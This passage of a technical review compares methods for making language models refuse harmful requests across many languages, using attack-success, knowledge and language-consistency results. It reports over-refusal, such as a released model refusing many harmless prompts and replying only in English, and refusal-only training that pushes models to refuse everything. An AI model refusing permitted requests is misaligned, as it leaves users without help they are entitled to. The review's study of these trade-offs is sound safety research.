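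The knowledge scores are also evidence against a general improvement. After SFT, they rose in Chinese and English but fell in the other 13 languages. They fell by 11 points in Arabic and 13 in Bengali, both of which were training languages.

### Data, learning rate and the reference model

SFT did much more damage than DPO in this study but seemed to do little in the Aya study. At least three differences could explain this: the data mixture, the learning rate and DPO's tie to the reference model.

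Training on refusals alone may teach the model to refuse every prompt, whereas including ordinary examples also trains it to answer. A high learning rate moves the model further from its starting point, which can help or harm performance. The reference model may also help DPO preserve general performance, because DPO makes smaller updates once the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one by a large enough margin relative to the reference model. SFT keeps training the model to reproduce the given refusals word by word, and its loss has no term that preserves the model's earlier abilities.

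The self-distillation study partly tests the reference model's role, because it also includes experiments with ORPO and SimPO, which don't use one. SimPO compares the two answers by their average log probability per token. rDPO, a version of DPO for data with unreliable labels, keeps the reference model.

| Training | Reference model | Knowledge, Llama-3 | Mathematics, Llama-3 | Knowledge, Qwen-2.5 | Mathematics, Qwen-2.5 |
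|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.17 | 56.04 | 58.26 | 63.89 |
| SFT | No | 17.65 | 20.84 | 50.55 | 52.95 |
| ORPO | No | 34.88 | 47.02 | 57.47 | 59.89 |
| SimPO | No | 35.31 | 47.78 | 57.16 | 55.20 |
| DPO | Yes | 41.53 | 53.13 | 58.04 | 62.91 |
| rDPO | Yes | 22.86 | 51.89 | 57.92 | 63.16 |

DPO preserved more general performance on every measure than ORPO and SimPO, which have no reference model, so the reference model may well help. But SimPO still preserved much more than SFT, and rDPO lost more than half of Llama-3's knowledge score despite having a reference model.

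ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss, so if that loss always did severe damage, ORPO should have done badly too. SFT may have run at a higher learning rate, which could explain why it did worse. All the methods shared the same search range, 5e-7 to 2e-5, but the paper doesn't report the rate chosen for each. SFT's rate could have been up to 40 times DPO's, so these results don't show how much of the damage came from the objective and how much from the learning rate.

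Li and colleagues saw mGPT lose fluency at higher DPO learning rates. This is better evidence that the learning rate matters, although their experiment used a different task and didn't include SFT.

The effect of mixing in ordinary data is harder to isolate. The Aya SFT run used a learning rate of 3e-5, above the top of the self-distillation study's range, and its model still improved on everyday requests, which suggests that the ordinary data protected general performance. But the two studies used different models and tests, and a model can win comparisons on everyday requests while losing knowledge. Running SFT with and without ordinary data, at the same learning rate and on the same tests, would show whether the ordinary data protects performance.

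DPO doesn't always need ordinary data to preserve knowledge. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* trained only on refusals, at a learning rate of 1e-6, and tested knowledge with Global MMLU in 11 languages. The 8B model scored 52.35% before DPO and between 52.04% and 52.36% after, depending on the training languages. The 70B model scored 72.97% before and at least 72.73% after. Removing the 8B model's refusals had already lowered its score by 1.1 points, more than any DPO run did.

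In the self-distillation study, by contrast, DPO lowered Llama-3's knowledge score by about 5 points even in German and Italian, which Global MMLU also covers. Both studies trained small Llama models with DPO on safety data alone, so the training settings or the preference pairs probably explain the different results.

### When the model replies in another language

In RefusEU, DPO hardly changed the 8B model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but it often changed the language of the model's replies, which such a test doesn't measure. The table gives the share of replies in the language of the prompt.

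| Prompt language | Ordinary chat model | Refusal removed | DPO on English only | DPO on all 12 languages | DPO on all but English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| French | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| German | 100.0% | 88.1% | 44.6% | 56.9% | 28.6% |
| Polish | 100.0% | 91.1% | 75.9% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Czech | 99.9% | 82.1% | 40.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
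| Slovak | 99.9% | 73.8% | 23.4% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| Slovenian | 98.6% | 87.1% | 43.7% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Latvian | 99.9% | 82.4% | 53.2% | 65.7% | 34.5% |

The paper describes the reductions after English-only training as nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, but in its detailed results they range from 41 to 50 percentage points. The starting model had already lost some consistency when its refusals were removed, so ordinary chat models may be less fragile.

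Training a model in a language doesn't reliably make it reply in that language. Adding 11 languages to the English data cut language consistency in French from 95.1% to 22.3%. After training on German refusals alone, the model replied in German to only 17.0% of German prompts. The researchers had filtered both answers in each pair by language, so the model can't simply have copied English replies to German prompts from the data.

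DPO's loss is a likely explanation. Both answers in a German preference pair are in German, so nothing stops an English refusal from gaining the probability that the harmful answer loses. SFT might keep the language more stable, but RefusEU has no SFT run to test this.

The 70B model almost always replied in the prompt's language after all four kinds of training. The one clear exception came after training on all 12 languages, when it replied in Italian to 86.1% of Italian prompts. Larger models may match the prompt's language more reliably, but the two models also differed in how other developers had removed their refusals.

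### Whether an English refusal serves a Slovak speaker

A refusal in English withholds dangerous instructions from a Slovak speaker as well as a refusal in Slovak does, so the language may not matter for preventing misuse. But a refusal often also needs to help the user, and an English one can't do that for someone who can't read English. A person who mentions suicide needs to understand the reply and find help nearby, and a person whose harmless request was refused by mistake needs to know how to rephrase it.

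The attack success rate (ASR) counts a refusal in another language as equal to one in the user's language, so it can rank a model higher even when it gives fewer safe answers that users can read. On Slovak prompts, the model trained on English refusals had an ASR of 3.6%, compared with 12.2% for the ordinary 8B chat model. If the language figures come from the same test prompts, the chat model gave a safe answer in Slovak to about 88% of them, and the trained model to at most 23%.

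GPT-OSS-20B, a released model, shows the same pattern. It had the lowest average ASR of the seven open models in the RefusEU evaluation, at about 1%, but replied in the prompt's language to only about 10% of non-English prompts. It almost always gave the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

RefusEU tested translating ordinary requests into English and the model's answers back into the original language. This improved the 8B models' answers in low-resource languages but helped the 70B models little. Translating refusals the same way could also help, but the developer would have to run a second model and risk mistranslation.

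### Fluency, correctness and variety

RefusEU tested the models' ordinary writing with 50 prompts per language, such as requests to rephrase a sentence or write a polite message. A judge model rated the fluency and correctness of each answer from 1 to 5.

In the six low-resource languages, the English-only 8B model averaged 2.45 for fluency but only 1.14 for correctness, close to the minimum. The ordinary chat model scored 2.67 for correctness in the same languages. The English-only model's answers read tolerably but hardly ever did what the user asked. Some may have been refusals, because the training data contained no harmless prompts, but the study doesn't report how many were.

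The size of the drop caused by DPO is uncertain. In the published tables, the starting model's fluency and correctness scores are identical to two decimal places in all six low-resource languages, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The low score after training still conflicts with the nearly unchanged knowledge score. The 70B model's correctness in these languages also fell after DPO, from 4.15 to between 3.31 and 3.71.

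Li and colleagues measured text quality after DPO training in English to reduce toxicity. Their measures included perplexity, which is higher when a continuation is less predictable to another language model, and the share of word pairs in the text that are distinct, a simple measure of variety. The figures are averages over 17 languages.

| Model | Perplexity, before | Perplexity, after | Distinct word pairs, before | Distinct word pairs, after |
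|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 18.74 | 23.68 | 0.825 | 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 18.56 | 25.38 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 19.07 | 21.59 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 14.31 | 17.01 | 0.801 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 16.27 | 19.93 | 0.803 | 0.743 |
| Aya 23, 8B | 15.84 | 18.32 | 0.781 | 0.660 |

Perplexity rose by between 13% and 37%. Li and colleagues treat this as a loss of fluency but point out a flaw in the measure. About 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, so a toxic continuation is often the most predictable one, and a well-written sentence that changes the subject would also raise perplexity.

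Fewer models lost variety in their output, but this loss is harder to dismiss. Aya 23's score for distinct word pairs fell by 15%, and mGPT and the two Llama models also became more repetitive, while the BLOOM models did not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has similarly pushed models towards one style in English.

Li and colleagues also gave the larger BLOOM model three multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score changed by more than 0.7 points. However, on one test, a multilingual version of MMLU, the model scored only 27% to 29% before DPO. Guessing would score about 25%, so that test could hardly have shown a loss.

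### Over-refusal

None of the main comparisons of SFT and DPO measures over-refusal. The Aya win rates suggest that the models don't refuse most ordinary requests, since a model that did could hardly have won 67% or 71% of its comparisons. But over-refusal is most likely on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Dolly-200 isn't a set of such prompts. An appendix to the self-distillation study mentions refusal rates on harmless queries, but none of the paper's 22 tables contains them. RefusEU has only harmful prompts.

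Suitable tests exist. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) introduced MORBench, a collection of 8,400 prompts in seven languages that seem toxic but deserve an answer. The harmless prompts in MSafeTemp cover more languages, including low-resource ones. Neuwinger and colleagues tested released models on these and on the matching harmful prompts, with the following averages for translated prompts:

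| Model | ASR, HarmBench | Over-refusal, HarmBench | ASR, WildGuardMix | Over-refusal, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS refused harmful requests about equally well, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless ones on the HarmBench templates. Strong protection therefore doesn't require as much over-refusal as GPT-OSS showed. The measured over-refusal rates are probably somewhat too high for every model, because native speakers disagreed with about a third of the harmless labels.

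These models have been through many kinds of training, so the table can't show what SFT or DPO contributed. Neuwinger and colleagues report that training on MSafeTemp with SFT followed by DPO reduced both attack success and over-refusal, but that result does not separate the effects of the two stages.

The direct evidence on the two methods comes from the Singlish and Hausa studies, whose results conflict. Adding DPO to SFT greatly increased refusals of harmless prompts in the Singlish study, where every preference pair favoured refusal, but reduced them in the Hausa study. Including harmless prompts in the training data may prevent this increase, since it kept such refusals rare in the Singlish KTO runs.

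## Methods built to fix the weaknesses of both

SFT and DPO both train on written answers, so a developer needs suitable answers in every target language. Machine translation supplies them cheaply but makes the most mistakes in low-resource languages, where models need the most help. Models trained with either method often remain less safe in those languages. In *MPO*, for example, neither method made much difference to Llama-3.1's attack success rate (ASR) on the Swahili MultiJail prompts.

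Most of the newer methods assume that a model already refuses well in English and try to extend that behaviour to other languages.

### The reward gap

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, starts from a measure of how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_+|}\log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_-|}\log \pi(y_- \mid x)$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by it stops long answers from looking unlikely just because they contain more tokens.

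The researchers calculated the gap for 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, translated into five other languages, and measured how often each model failed on the same prompts.

| Language | Llama-3.1, gap | Llama-3.1, ASR | Gemma-2, gap | Gemma-2, ASR | Qwen2.5, gap | Qwen2.5, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
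| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

A gap of 1.58 means that Llama-3.1 gave a typical token of the safe English answer about 4.9 times the probability of a typical token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the ratio was only 1.05.

Within each model, languages with small gaps generally had high failure rates. The gap is less useful for comparing models, since Qwen2.5 had a larger English gap than Llama-3.1 but failed more often in English.

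### Pulling other languages towards English

MPO trains the model to match its gap in each target language to its original gap in English:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,\mathrm{RG}^{t} - \mathrm{RG}^{d})^2\big]$$

RG*ᵗ* is the current model's gap in the target language. RG*ᵈ* is a frozen copy's gap on the English version of the same prompt and answers. The scaling factor β has a different role from the β in DPO.

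Suppose β is 1, the English gap is 1.6 and the Swahili gap is 0.1. The loss is then 2.25. If training widens the Swahili gap to 1.1, the loss falls to 0.25, and at 1.6 it reaches zero. Beyond 1.6 the loss rises again and pulls the gap back, whereas DPO always rewards a wider margin. This contradicts an appendix to the paper, according to which a model that has passed its target will keep or widen its gap. The Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 runs used a β of 1.5, so their loss was lowest at two thirds of the English gap.

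Like the DPO loss, this one can fall while the refusal itself becomes less likely.

A second term protects the model's existing abilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h^{d} - h^{d}_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2\big]$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at the last token of the English prompt, and the term penalises any movement away from the original state. The full loss is the sum of the two terms.

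In the Llama-3.1 run, removing the second term, which holds the English states in place, lowered the attack success rate on MultiJail slightly, from 5.98% to 4.87%, but made ordinary answers worse. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, the score fell from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali, but only from 7.25 to 7.19 in English. The term therefore mainly protected answer quality in the other languages.

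### Results on three models

The target languages were Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. The table compares MPO with the best of nine other training methods on each test.

| Model and test | Before | Best other method | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 31.91% | 11.48% | 5.98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-X | 20.86% | 3.51% | 2.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed-language prompts | 18.10% | 3.49% | 1.59% |
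| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 10.95% | 8.78% | 6.77% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-X | 3.71% | 2.57% | 1.97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, mixed-language prompts | 4.76% | 4.78% | 1.90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 37.62% | 33.18% | 30.32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench-X | 25.26% | 23.48% | 18.24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed-language prompts | 34.60% | 30.16% | 26.35% |

On Llama-3.1, MPO cut the MultiJail failure rate from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili. Qwen2.5 still failed on 92.4% of Swahili prompts after MPO. The table's results for Qwen2.5 use Chinese instead of English as the model language. With English, its average MultiJail failure rate fell only to 35.61%.

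General knowledge changed by less than a point on average in all three models, and mathematics scores rose slightly.

MPO still needs written answers. Its training data contained 100 translated preference pairs per language, although the review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes it as working without preference pairs in each target language. MPO seems less affected by poor translations than DPO. When Llama-3.1 translated the preference data itself, the MultiJail average was 34.45% after DPO with an added SFT term and 5.61% after MPO on data made the same way.

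### How much the English target matters

The researchers also replaced the English gap with a fixed target for every prompt. A target of 0.1 made Llama-3.1 much less safe, raising its MultiJail ASR from 31.91% to 56.91%. A target of 2.0 lowered the rate to 2.12% but reduced the MT-Bench average from 5.17 to 4.47. These runs are better evidence that changing the gap changes a model's behaviour than the table of gaps is.

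A fixed target of 1.58, the average English gap in the training data, gave an ASR of 5.13%, compared with 5.98% for full MPO. The difference is about 16 answers out of 1,890, which chance could easily produce. The MT-Bench averages were also close, at 5.17 and 5.25 respectively. A single well-chosen number may therefore work about as well as a target for each prompt, although the paper calls the fixed target's benefit limited and concludes that separate targets are better.

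Freezing the English gap was essential for Llama-3.1. When the researchers calculated it from the model in training instead, the English ASR rose from 14.6% to 56.5%. Because both gaps could then change, training could bring them closer together by shrinking the English one.

### A model that teaches itself

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* removes the written answers. In ordinary distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). Here, both are copies of the same model, but the teacher receives more information.

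Suppose the training prompt asks in Javanese how to make a pipe bomb. The student receives only the Javanese prompt. The teacher also receives the English version, with an instruction to reason in English and then answer in Javanese. The English version makes the teacher more likely to refuse, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, x^{*}, c, y_{<k})\big)\right]$$

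In this formula, *x* is the Javanese prompt, *x\** is the English version and *c* is the instruction. *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities. Training updates only the student.

In the on-policy version of self-distillation, the student writes the answer *y*, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every token. If the student starts to comply, it can learn from the teacher how to continue more safely. In the off-policy version, the teacher writes the answer. SFT trains the model only on which token came next in a written answer, while self-distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

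The weight *w* is larger where the teacher's confidence score is high and the student gives the teacher's most likely token a low probability. If the confidence score is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the raw weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the raw weight is 0.045. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 across the answer.

This rule responds to any confident disagreement, whether or not it concerns safety. In a check on two models, tokens that GPT-4o marked as important to the safety decision received about 1.6 to 1.7 times the weight of other tokens. The weighting helped, but on-policy training without it produced most of the improvement, reducing Llama-3's MultiJail ASR from 21.21% to 3.33%.

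### What self-distillation achieved

The table gives the on-policy version's average results across all the languages in each test.

| Model | MultiJail, before | MultiJail, after | PKU-SafeRLHF, before | PKU-SafeRLHF, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 21.21% | 2.03% | 15.82% | 1.78% | 48.17 | 48.16 | 56.04 | 58.11 |
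| Llama-2-7B | 22.03% | 2.48% | 21.88% | 3.90% | 32.05 | 31.97 | 10.95 | 11.64 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.68% | 10.04% | 22.08% | 7.62% | 64.65 | 66.76 | 64.87 | 74.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.26% | 5.94% | 19.70% | 6.04% | 58.26 | 58.80 | 63.89 | 63.89 |

Llama-2's mathematics score after training is recalculated from the scores for the 11 languages, because the published average of 12.80 is too high. As with SFT, Qwen-3's gain in mathematics may be largely due to the format of its answers.

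In the six languages left out of training, Llama-3's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 28.9% to 2.5%, compared with about 12% after SFT or DPO. Qwen-2.5's rate in Swahili fell from 99.0% to 33.3%, and most of the remaining failures were meaningless answers. The study's tables don't include language consistency, so some of these gains could come from safe answers in another language.

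Self-distillation doesn't automatically preserve general ability. The choice of information for the teacher had a large effect on Llama-3:

| Extra information for the teacher | MultiJail ASR | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt and reasoning instruction | 2.03% | 48.16 |
| English prompt only | 6.98% | 30.31 |
| Reasoning instruction only | 8.00% | 34.56 |
| A written refusal | 11.55% | 18.58 |

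The teacher's own MultiJail ASR was 3.75%, so supplying the English prompt and the instruction made the untrained model almost as safe as the trained one. A developer with a reliable translation system could use this approach without training, but would have to translate every request, which the trained model does not require.

A stronger teacher isn't necessarily better. On Qwen-3-8B, using a larger Qwen model as the teacher gave an attack success rate of 12.07% on MultiJail, compared with 10.04% for self-distillation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe another experiment in which open models learned refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in the training data raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 percentage points, and filtering them out reduced the increase.

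### Costs and limits of self-distillation

Self-distillation takes longer to train because it generates and compares answers during training. One pass through the data on Llama-3 took 2.10 hours on a single processor, compared with 1.05 hours for SFT and 1.35 for DPO. But when all three methods had only 30 minutes, self-distillation still had the lowest MultiJail ASR, at 2.69%, compared with 12.28% for SFT and 11.09% for DPO.

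The model must already be safe in English, or in whichever language guides the teacher. If the teacher complies with a harmful request, the student learns to comply too. Chinese also worked as the guiding language for Qwen-3, although the MultiJail ASR was 1.75 points higher than with English.

Self-distillation also needs accurate translations of the prompts. A mistranslation gives the teacher and student different requests, so the teacher's answer may not suit the student's prompt. In a language without a proofread collection like XSafety, a developer would not have to pay for written answers but would still have to pay for accurately translated prompts.

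### Training only the parts involved in refusal

Two other methods still use SFT and translated answers but change only a small part of the model. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, for neurons involved in refusal. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a matrix in those layers.

Each neuron's importance was measured by how much switching it off on its own changed the model's output. A language's safety neurons were those in the top 3% of their layer on harmful prompts but not on ordinary prompts. The shared safety neurons were those in both the English set and another language's set.

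Switching off each language's safety neurons raised Llama-3.1's average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.5% to 67.5%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to 34.3%. Switching off the shared neurons had a smaller effect, raising the average outside English from 35.1% to 40.7%, compared with 36.5% for random neurons. This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that the damage was comparable to switching off all the safety neurons.

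Zhang and colleagues then ran SFT on translated refusals, updating only the English safety neurons, which make up 0.51% to 0.57% of the model's parameters. The table compares this with training random neurons and training the whole model.

| Model, MultiJail | Before | Random neurons | Whole model | Safety neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 5.12% | 8.84% | 1.59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.86% | 19.46% | 9.25% | 8.75% |
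| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47% | 13.06% | 3.76% | 2.22% |

On Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, training only the safety neurons improved safety clearly more than training random neurons, but only slightly more than training the whole model. The larger benefit was in general performance. Training all of Gemma-2 lowered its knowledge score from 79.04 to 12.88, while training only its safety neurons left the score at 79.36.

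Miao and colleagues extended the idea from single neurons to pathways, which are connected pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. A pair qualifies if its neurons tend to be active together on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones. It also qualifies if setting the first neuron to its usual value for ordinary prompts changes the second. They train only the parameters linked to English pathways, which make up between 0.46% and 0.71% of the model.

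| Model, MultiJail | Before | Random pathways | LoRA | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 9.61% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.11% | 26.94% | 24.90% | 8.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91% | 8.96% | 5.94% | 4.97% |

On Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, ordinary LoRA did about as well. Random pathways also produced most of the improvement on Llama-3.1, so the choice of pathways mattered much less there than the SFT itself.

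The strongest evidence for choosing pathways comes from Qwen3. Using only pairs that were active together (4,773 pathways) gave an ASR of 23.49%. Surprisingly, adding the other kind lowered the ASR to 8.29%, although it raised the total by only 265 pathways, to 5,038. Repeated runs would show whether those few extra pathways matter so much.

Both methods also reduced failures in languages left out of training. Training Gemma-2's pathways without the test language lowered its average attack success rate on MultiJail across five languages from 10.10% to 3.87%. In Bengali, the rate fell from 13.02% to 7.30%.

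### Consistency between languages and direct edits

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training loss that encourages the model to represent the same prompt similarly in every language. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the term aligns the directions of the model's internal vectors for a prompt's different language versions. If the vectors for the English and Swahili versions of a harmful request point the same way, a refusal learned in English should also apply in Swahili.

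This method needs translated prompts but no answers in the target languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* points out that it can still rely on English answers. The method seems best suited to global harms, because making a model treat languages more alike could be unhelpful when a phrase is harmless in one culture and offensive in another.

Other methods edit a model directly. Sparse Weight Editing calculates a change to a small set of weights that moves harmful prompts in low-resource languages towards the model's existing safety mechanism. Another method copies layers important to safety from a model that is safe in a high-resource language into one specialised in a low-resource language. Soteria adjusts only the attention components that contribute to harmful answers in a particular language.

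### Recipes that combine several stages

Some published recipes use SFT as a first stage before preference training. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which researchers translated preference data with a large Llama model, filtered it for quality, and ran SFT followed by DPO. The 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. For a low-resource language, money may therefore be better spent on careful filtering than on more translation.

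Reinforcement learning can also follow SFT. MrGuard and ConsistentGuard, two multilingual safety classifiers in the same review, use SFT and then a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. ConsistentGuard, which needed only 1,000 training examples, adds a third stage to make the model's reasoning agree across languages. Both models only label text as safe or unsafe, so their results may not apply to a chat model that also has to write useful answers.

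### Baselines decide much of the ranking

Each new method performs best in the paper that introduced it, where its developers also chose or tuned the competing methods. In its own paper, MPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons of average ASR. When *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* tested MPO as a baseline on four models and two benchmarks, MPO beat DPO in only four of the eight comparisons. On Llama-3, MPO raised the MultiJail ASR in Bengali, one of the training languages, from 14.0% to 22.2%. MPO preserved general ability more consistently, keeping average knowledge scores within 0.3 points of the starting model's in all four cases.

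Like Miao and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues reuse DPO results from *MPO*, but their baseline measurements differ from that paper's. They report a Korean MultiJail ASR of 30.5% for the untrained Llama-3.1, while *MPO* reports 52.4%. Their trained model and the DPO model therefore lack a reliable common baseline.

Their LoRA results also probably contain a copying error. The paper gives the same two failure rates, 33.06% and 2.66%, for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and uses the Gemma-2 figure as evidence that LoRA can make a model less safe. Miao and colleagues found that LoRA made Gemma-2 much safer.

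The comparison between neuron training and pathway training is also uncertain. Miao and colleagues report average MultiJail rates on Llama-3.1 of 5.27% for neuron training and 4.58% for pathway training. Their neuron figure for Bengali is 10.03%, but the original paper gives 6.03%. With the original figure, neuron training would average 4.47%, so the two methods are effectively tied on this test.

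Neither these two papers nor the self-distillation study compares self-distillation with neuron or pathway training. A direct comparison would need to use the same starting model, prompts and test languages, and tune each method's settings separately.
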